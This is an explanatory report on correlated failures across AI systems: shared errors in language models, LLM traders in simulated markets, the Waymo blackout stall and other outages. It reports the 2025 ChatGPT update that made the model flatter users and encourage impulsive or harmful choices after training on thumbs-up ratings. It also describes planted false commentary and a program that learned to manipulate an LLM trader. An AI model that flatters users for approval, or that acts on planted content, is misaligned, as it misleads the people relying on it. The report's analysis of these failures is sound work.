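Two models can be wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent, because some questions are harder for both. For example, each might be wrong on 40 per cent of questions, and both wrong on 25 per cent. An analyst who ignores difficulty would expect both to be wrong on only 16 per cent and conclude that the models share blind spots. In this example, differences in difficulty explain the entire excess.

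Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result and measured how strongly these differences were correlated for each pair of models. Most pairs were strongly correlated when the formula left out the difficulty term. Including it shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative.

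However, the difficulty of a question isn't known in advance, so Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own answers. This method can hide shared faults. If every model on a leaderboard misreads dates such as 03/04, they all get the date questions wrong, and the analyst classifies those questions as hard and finds no excess agreement. The analyst could detect the shared fault only if the leaderboard included a model that read the dates correctly.

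When all the models in a comparison are similar, the analysis can fail to show that their errors are correlated. The researchers demonstrated this with 57 small models that predicted people's incomes from census data. Forty were random forests, which all use the same method and so should make similar errors. The correlation between the forests practically disappeared when the researchers analysed them alone, and became visible when they added other kinds of models. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and then added other companies'.

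Their Theorem 1 shows that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the models agree, there is a null model in which they answer independently given each question's hidden features. To prove this, they assign each question a type that fixes which models answer it correctly. With three models, there are eight possible types. Once the type is known, every model's result is certain, so knowing one model's result doesn't help predict another's. This null model fits the data perfectly but explains nothing. Data alone therefore can't prove that models are too much alike, and analysts have to justify what they count as ordinary difficulty.

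Jo and colleagues reach no conclusion about the models on HELM, which may be independent or may all be too similar to tell. On Hugging Face, they conclude that some monoculture exists. The models there fall into two clusters that roughly match developer and model family, but not overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is evidence that related models fail alike, which is less worrying for a customer who buys two unrelated models, provided they can find out which ones are related.

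Other results point to a modest effect. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 language models and found that the models are similar but that different prompts produce some variety. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, as they would if some models lacked a particular piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, little pattern remained beyond overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters, and that preference came mainly from one small model. However, this method would miss a blind spot shared by all 24 models, because it can only detect groups of questions on which the models' results differ.

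Toups and colleagues found that independent systems could produce the joint failures in their data if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they considered extreme. Comparing models with people gives some independent information about difficulty, and for one set of faces they also had labels from ten people. The systems failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but also on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Those faces were not hard for people, so something about the systems must have made them hard.

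### Counting the cases that every model gets wrong

Some practical questions can be answered without settling this dispute. Toups and colleagues point out that joint failures harm people whatever the cause. A patient whom every available model misdiagnoses is harmed whether the case was difficult or the models shared a fault. Without a null model, an organisation can still count how often all the models it might use are wrong, how often a second model corrects the first and how often a human expert would have done better. The cause matters when someone tries to reduce the failures. If a case is hard because the image is blurred, switching to another supplier's model won't help, but a better photograph might. If the models all learned from too few images of dark skin, a model with different training data could help.

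Researchers have to count directly how often three or more models fail together, because they can't deduce it from the correlations between pairs of models. For instance, three models, A, B and C, might take either of two tests with four questions. On the first test, A and B miss question 1, A and C miss question 2, B and C miss question 3, and all three get question 4 right. On the second, all three miss question 1, and then A alone misses question 2, B alone misses question 3 and C alone misses question 4. On both tests, each model misses two questions and each pair has one miss in common, so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet all three models miss the same question only on the second test.

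| Question | Wrong on the first test | Wrong on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

On both tests, each model misses two questions and each pair of models misses one question in common, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But on the first test the three models never all miss the same question, while on the second they all miss a quarter of the questions.

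Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations in failure between every pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. Some of the 17 problems may also have a wrong answer in the key, in which case every good model would appear to fail them.

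The test format made a large difference to how often all the models failed on the same question. For every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found at least one correct answer among the 52 models with complete results. When models answered 79 questions from the same set without options, all of them failed on 10. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models knew nothing and each picked one of four options at random, the chance that none would be right is about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make it look as though some model always knows the answer. Most people don't supply four options when they ask a chatbot a question, so the free-response result is more relevant to them.

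Chen's results also show that the models differ in useful ways. The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the maths problems, but 94.8 per cent were solved by at least one of the 67 models. More than two thirds of the best model's failures were therefore problems that some other model could solve. But it is hard to know which model to believe. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four methods of choosing a model based on the wording of the question, and none was reliably better than always using the best one.

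Majority votes among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three, because the two weaker models could outvote it. When Chen matched models for accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. Using models from different suppliers can therefore add some protection, but mainly when the models are about equally good.

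### Different failure rates do not mean different failures

The models that Chen tested differ greatly in how often they fail. On the science questions they answered in both formats, the best model got 91 per cent right when it could see the options, compared with an average of 66 per cent. Such differences are a good reason to choose one model over another for a given task, but they don't show that the models fail on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, which make 100 and 50 errors in 1,000 cases. At these error rates, both models are wrong in about 5 cases if their errors are independent, but in 50 if the more accurate model fails only where the other also fails. In the second situation, the weaker model never catches a mistake by the stronger one.

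Gorbett and colleagues write the rate of joint error as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Lowering either error rate reduces the first term, while choosing a less similar model reduces the second. A customer who gives up accuracy to get variety can therefore end up with more joint errors.

Researchers tested whether models make the same mistakes by having 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier. With both classifiers, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors. With one, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other, this share rose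 from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so which two models a customer picks matters far more than whether they come from different families. An input designed to attack one model may also work against others.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer that uses a competitor's model to audit its own may therefore get a more favourable report than its model deserves.

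Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some of these errors without an answer key. An auditor asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept both, they share an error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the auditor can be certain they share an error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the auditor can't tell that the statement they both accepted is false.

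## Language-model traders given the same false information

Traders who make the same mistake change the price at which everyone else buys and sells, so a shared error in a market can harm people who never used the model. Ross and colleagues studied this in three experiments with language models as traders in simulated markets. The models' tendency to trade alike brought prices closer to their true value when the information was good, but pushed prices away from it when every trader received the same false commentary. Financial supervisors have warned about correlated AI trading in real markets, but so far they have mainly measured how many firms depend on the same suppliers.

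### Seven models and 64 market scenarios

In the first experiment, seven models each decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The scenarios differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario.

If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, buying it pushes the price towards its true value. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that predicts its orders from the gap between value and price, then subtracted the prediction from the actual order. If the line predicts an order for 20 units and the model orders 26, the remainder is 6. When many models trade, correlated remainders push the price in one direction instead of cancelling out.

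Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, those with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability with a general knowledge and reasoning exam or with people's votes between chatbots' answers. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would lower the variance only to 0.010, the floor in the variance formula, and would reduce the standard deviation by just under a third. The two variances imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between models' remainders.

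Pairs of models from the same developer were not detectably more alike than other pairs, which fits the finding that models from different companies often share errors on exams. But the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out an effect of sharing a developer.

The link with capability is also less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would make their remainders look less correlated even if they had the same leanings. A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, either, since two models that respond sensibly to the same analyst's view will have correlated remainders. The models were also fairly modest for 2026, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

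### When more model traders improve prices

The second experiment simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", programs that buy and sell at random. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value. After each round, the price rose if traders had ordered more purchases than sales, and fell if they had ordered fewer.

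The more noise traders the researchers replaced with models, the closer the price came to the true value. With only model traders, the remaining error was about 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest error, because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap.

The comparison favors the models because they received a signal of the asset's true value and the noise traders did not. It still shows that correlated trading isn't harmful in itself. When the asset was too cheap, all the copies bought it, and the price rose faster than it would have if some had waited.

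### One price jump with false commentary

In the third experiment, every trader also received eight market comments in each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the adversarial version, all eight claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 per cent and told traders to use the lower estimate.

Suppose the price is 100 when the true value jumps to 120. A trader who believes that a signal of 120 is 25 to 30 per cent too high would infer a true value of about 92 to 96.

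| | Neutral commentary | False commentary |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 120 | 120 |
| Signal | About 120 | About 120 |
| Trader's estimate of the value | About 120 | About 92–96 |
| Current price | 100 | 100 |
| Order | Buy | Sell |
| Movement of the price | Up, towards 120 | Down, away from 120 |

The traders stop selling when the price reaches about 94, because the asset then seems correctly priced to them. It is actually 26 points too cheap, and another thousand traders given the same commentary would only add to the selling.

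With neutral commentary, every order the models placed moved the price in the right direction. With false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. These figures are above zero partly because a completely misled trader sometimes trades in the right direction. For example, if the price is 80 and the trader's false estimate is 94, the trader buys, which is correct when the asset is worth 120.

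Ross and colleagues report that the average pricing error in markets with only model traders reached five to seven times that in a market with only noise traders. The false claim alone does not seem to explain such a large error. If random trading keeps the price near 100, the average error is about 10 points, because the true value is 100, 120 and 90 for about a third of the time each. Traders who followed the commentary exactly would hold the price 20 to 30 per cent below the true value, which gives an average error of 21 to 31 points, or two to three times as much. To reach five times, they would have to keep selling far below even the false estimate. The comparison may instead be with a lower baseline, such as the same models with neutral commentary. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

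### Obedience and missing traders

The instruction to use the lower estimate makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that sells may be following the instruction rather than judging the commentary more reliable than the signal. Sonnet traded in the wrong direction most often, which would fit this explanation if more capable models follow instructions more closely. A better test would present the same false claim without the instruction, or alongside commentary that contradicts the claim.

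Other experiments suggest that models can be misled without an explicit order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes one in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had placed in their prompts. In another, a program that learned by trial and error controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed the mood of the posts, and its own profit rose by about 50 per cent. Someone could therefore have a financial motive to plant false commentary. Nagaraj and Lee show in theory that this motive can grow when many firms share a model. If an attack costs the same however many firms it affects, each additional firm makes it more profitable.

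The third experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model. Each market contained copies of only one model, but all the traders also read the same commentary. Traders using unrelated models would have made the same error if they had relied on that commentary. In the researchers' mathematical framework, mixing models from different families can reduce errors specific to one family, but not errors that come from information everyone receives. They did not run a market with mixed models, so they can't say how much protection mixing would give.

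The experiment had three models and three runs in each condition, and no informed trader who would bet against the crowd. In a real market, a fund with its own analysts could buy the asset at 94, expecting to sell it at 120, and its purchases would push the price back up. But real markets also contain traders who have borrowed money and may have to sell when prices fall, which could make an error worse. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that features missing from their simulation could strengthen or weaken the effect.

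### Less herding than people

Other experiments have found that language models are less likely than people to copy one another's trades. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who work for the US Federal Reserve system, repeated an earlier experiment using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run the original with 32 finance professionals in London.

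The asset in this experiment is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue. White appears 70 per cent of the time if the asset is worth 100, and 30 per cent of the time if it is worth 0. Eight traders act in turn, and each sees the earlier trades. A trader herds by ignoring their own signal and doing what most earlier traders did.

In the first version, the price takes full account of earlier trades, so herding never pays. The price starts at 50. If the first two traders buy, which suggests that both saw white, the price rises to

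100 × 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5

Suppose the third trader sees blue. Two white signals and one blue signal imply a 70 per cent chance that the asset is worth 100, so it is worth 70 on average. The trader should sell at 84.5 rather than join the buyers.

In the second version, something may or may not have happened to change the asset's value, so the price reacts slowly to trades. But a trader with a signal knows that something has happened. After several purchases, the asset can still be cheap enough that even a trader with a blue signal should buy.

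| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| First version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the trader chose not to trade on one or both signals. When the models did ignore their signals, they always traded against the majority.

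Part of the reason was that, in nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models mistakenly calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored what the earlier trades implied. One model bought at 15.52 despite a blue signal, because that signal by itself implies a value of 30. But four earlier traders in a row had sold, so the asset was probably worthless.

The same mistake cost the models money in the second version. Herding would have been the best choice in 37 per cent of decisions, but the models never herded. When Hansen and Lee added a prompt that identified when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tuned its models for profit might therefore cause some of the herding that the untuned models avoided.

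### Trading alike without copying

Herding means traders copy each other, whereas the errors in the other study had a common cause, the false commentary. Traders who always follow their own information won't copy others' mistakes, but they will all make the same bad trade if that information comes from the same false source. The low rate of herding is therefore compatible with the large shared errors in the false-commentary experiment. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separately drawn signal and left the effects of relying on similar models for later research.

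One variation of the experiment shows how a market could fail even if no trader copies another. It used red for good news and green for bad news, the reverse of the usual association in Western markets. The instructions explained the colours, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. A market made up of copies of this model would have traded in the wrong direction every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer but also now old, behaved much as it had with the original colours, so improvements in models may remove some faults of this kind.

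Simulated markets have also produced different results on bubbles, in which prices rise far above an asset's true value. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), model traders usually kept prices near the true value and seldom produced the booms and crashes that occur with people. But their final portfolios varied less in value than people's, which suggests that they used less varied strategies.

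*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports more human-like behaviour, although the models acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. This consistency would help when the expectations were accurate but cause losses when they were wrong. Another simulation in the survey, with up to 1,000 model investors, produced bubbles as optimism spread among them.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with algorithms that learn by trial and error. The learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

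Evidence from real trading can't settle these disagreements yet. Economists have standard measures of herding, but none of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied one to AI agents in live markets.

### What supervisors have observed

Supervisors have better evidence about which suppliers financial firms use than about how AI affects prices. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI. A third of uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three largest suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers firms named and 73 per cent of the cloud providers.

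A later international survey covered 352 financial firms, as well as AI vendors and regulators. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 76 per cent of the firms used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's. The figures total more than 100 per cent because many firms use several suppliers. They can't be compared directly with the 44 per cent in the UK survey, which is a share of all the suppliers named, not of firms.

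Firms that use the same supplier don't necessarily make the same trades. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents and a fund that uses it to choose investments both count as users. Four of the five most common uses in the Cambridge survey were in back-office work. But 52 per cent of firms were trying or using AI agents, and 23 per cent had moved beyond pilot projects.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. A year later Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms did not seem to have adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would threaten the financial system. She added that the risks were likely to grow, possibly fast, because firms intended to use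 more of both.

Supervisors have little data for detecting harm from AI traders acting alike, so the lack of observed harm is only weak evidence that the traders don't act alike. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. The board listed market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers among the risks that are especially hard to monitor.

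### What supervisors fear

The Bank of England's main concern about trading is that funds will hold similar positions and have to sell them together. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money. If the bonds fall by 5 per cent, the fund loses half its own money, and its lenders may require it to sell. Its sales push the price down further, which can force other funds holding the same bonds to sell too. Similar AI models could make this more likely by leading many funds to buy the same bonds. The Bank also describes ways AI could help, such as better risk management that keeps funds from borrowing too much, or more personalised investment advice that makes portfolios less alike.

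Other supervisors share the concern. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, as Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. *Progress and peril*, a chapter in the June 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls for supervisors to see more of how market participants use AI, so that they can detect correlated positions, herding and collusion between algorithms. These statements identify possible risks and do not report that any have materialised.

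The closest precedents did not involve language models. Ross and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off market values. As an example of dependence on suppliers, the Bank of England cites a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that interrupted some banking and payment services in July 2024. These events show that automated traders can amplify one another's selling and that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms.

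A supplier's mistake can cause harm without causing an outage. The Bank of England considers a case where many lenders use the same flawed model component, underestimate the same risks and lend too cheaply until the losses appear. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that rules designed to keep financial services running can miss such a fault. A lending model may process every application on time while its decisions become steadily less accurate, and a monitor that checks only whether the service is available won't detect the problem.

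In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for how financial institutions govern, develop and use AI. Such practices can improve each firm's controls, but a firm could follow them all and still trade in the same direction as everyone else. The Bank of England is working with authorities in other countries on simulations to find out when AI traders would herd, and whether changing the traders' objectives could prevent it.

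The UK Treasury can place a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system under direct supervision. Members of Parliament had asked it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury had not designated any company, and officials were still gathering evidence.

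## A stalled robotaxi fleet and a faulty ChatGPT update

Financial supervisors have not yet reported any harm from AI traders acting alike. Outside finance, two companies have explained in some detail how one of their systems failed in many places at once. Driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, stood still at junctions across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Eight months earlier, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them far too readily.

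Waymo's cars run on a specialised driving system rather than a general-purpose model, so their failures don't indicate how often language models fail. The case is useful because it shows how the rule in each car led to the blocked street.

### Why the cars waited

On Saturday 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. A car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly. The worker does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

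The first lights went out around noon, and for several hours Waymo saw no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo does not explain why the surge came so late. The sun set at about that time, so darkness or evening traffic may have lowered the cars' confidence.

Such a queue can form suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If requests rise by about 43%, to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes, long enough to block a junction.

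The cars' requests for advice caused a failure because so many cars made them at once and depended on the same staff. Organisations that share too few repair crews face a similar problem. One car pausing to ask for advice would have done no harm, so testing a single car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

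Robotaxis also blocked each other, as shown in images that law professor Bryant Walker Smith cited in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system and its remote staff treat each car as independent.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop a car could not end without help. The car drove on autonomously after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

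Waymo says that not all of these stops happened at dark lights, since some cars were stuck behind other traffic. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), adds that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark light, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings. But an average success rate is a poor measure of the damage, because a single stationary car can block a street for everyone behind it.

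### An ambulance 40 minutes late

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., although Waymo had suspended its taxi service at about 5.55. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear cars already stuck on the streets.

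A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, though a first crew had already arrived. Stalled cars also obstructed public transport in seven of the reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

The queue of requests did not cause all of this. At 2.20 p.m., well before the surge, firefighters arriving at the substation where the power cut had begun had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

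The surge also slowed the telephone line that emergency workers use to report a stuck car. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. At a later hearing, which the county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarised, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests.

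How much harm the cars did is uncertain. The city accepts that it can't easily separate their effects from those of the power cut, which also forced two rail services to run fewer trains. Emergency operators took about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and most of them were unrelated to driverless cars. But city staff were too busy to record every incident. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved one of its cars, while the city found at least four. The late ambulance is the most serious documented effect, and the filing does not report what happened to the patient.

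### One instruction to every car

Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced a software update for its whole fleet (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The company had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first put cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo now has an alert for staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often.

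By the time of the hearing, Waymo was reporting a further change. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This removes the queue, but it also means that nobody checks the cars' decisions at each junction. Any weakness in how the software handles unlit traffic lights could therefore affect the whole fleet.

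The change also deals with only one trigger. On 18 November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Another fleet stalled without a power cut on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and passengers could not get out for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police told Reuters (2026) of a "system failure" while the investigation was still under way. The Wuhan stall trapped more people, but the San Francisco one is better evidence of how a stall develops.

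### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count. The updated model praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the source for the dates.

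| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a full explanation |

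OpenAI blamed the way it had combined several changes to post-training. In one stage of post-training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

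Adding such a signal can change what a model learns. Suppose, for example, that someone asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the frank answer gets 6.8 points (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5) and the flattering one 7.2 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9), so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal's scores are unchanged.

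The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so how much each contributed remains unknown. In its first, shorter explanation, OpenAI had also blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

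### Why trial users did not stop it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version in place of the old one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from the user trial.

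The trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people press thumbs-up, and it had just trained the model partly on those same ratings. If flattery earns approval, it raises the score in both training and the trial. The same problem arises when one language model grades another's work and shares its mistakes. The expert testers used a different standard, and they were the only ones who noticed something.

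A trial can also be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose the new version led one user in 100,000 to make a harmful decision. A trial with 10,000 people would have about a one in ten chance of including even one such case, and OpenAI might not have recognised it. Among 500 million users, there would be 5,000 cases. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the trial or an estimate of the harm.

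The evidence of harm consists mostly of individual conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells one from Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement and it replied with sayings praising hunger. The exchange shows that the model could give dangerous answers, but not how often it did so or how many people acted on them.

### How far one reversal could repair the damage

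Within two days, the update reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Tuesday, OpenAI had restored the previous version for all of them, and users did not have to install anything or know about the fault.

OpenAI could fix the problem for all users at once, but only after noticing it, which took most of the weekend. Users complained about the exaggerated praise, which is easier to spot than a slight bias. Reversing the update could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

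Some faults also block their own repair. The standard example is the CrowdStrike failure, which did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the company's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some US emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

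CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the computers crashed whenever they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to delete the faulty file from each machine individually. Six days later, about 97 per cent of the affected systems were working again. A fault in a model that runs on the developer's own servers would seldom stop customers' computers from starting. But an AI agent with permission to change settings or delete files could do so, and the developer could not recover the deleted files by restoring the old model.

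### Outages at model suppliers

Model suppliers have had many shorter failures. The best documented one of 2026 began at 7.44 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July, when users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex began getting errors. OpenAI (2026) traced them to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system had extended a routine job to the wrong network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic began discarding data. Service returned fully at about 2.26 p.m.

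In its report, OpenAI says only that "some users" lost service. They could have included anyone whose product depends on the programming interface. OpenAI gives no numbers and names no customers, so the report does not show whether a hospital or a bank had to stop work.

Two days later, OpenAI restored service after a faulty configuration, but an automatic system then installed the same configuration again. OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate report that a bug had kept engineers' block on the configuration from working. The speed of a central repair therefore varies greatly, even when one company controls the system. Both times in the table run from the start of each failure. The row for 14 July, which covers an overload of ChatGPT's website after a routing change, comes from another report by OpenAI (2026).

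| Failure | Time until the faulty change was reversed | Time until service was back to normal | What slowed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 4 days to begin | About 5 days | OpenAI took until Sunday to recognise the fault |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | More than 6 days | Crashed computers could not download the correction |
| ChatGPT website, 14 July 2026 | About 40 minutes | About 40 minutes | Nothing reported |
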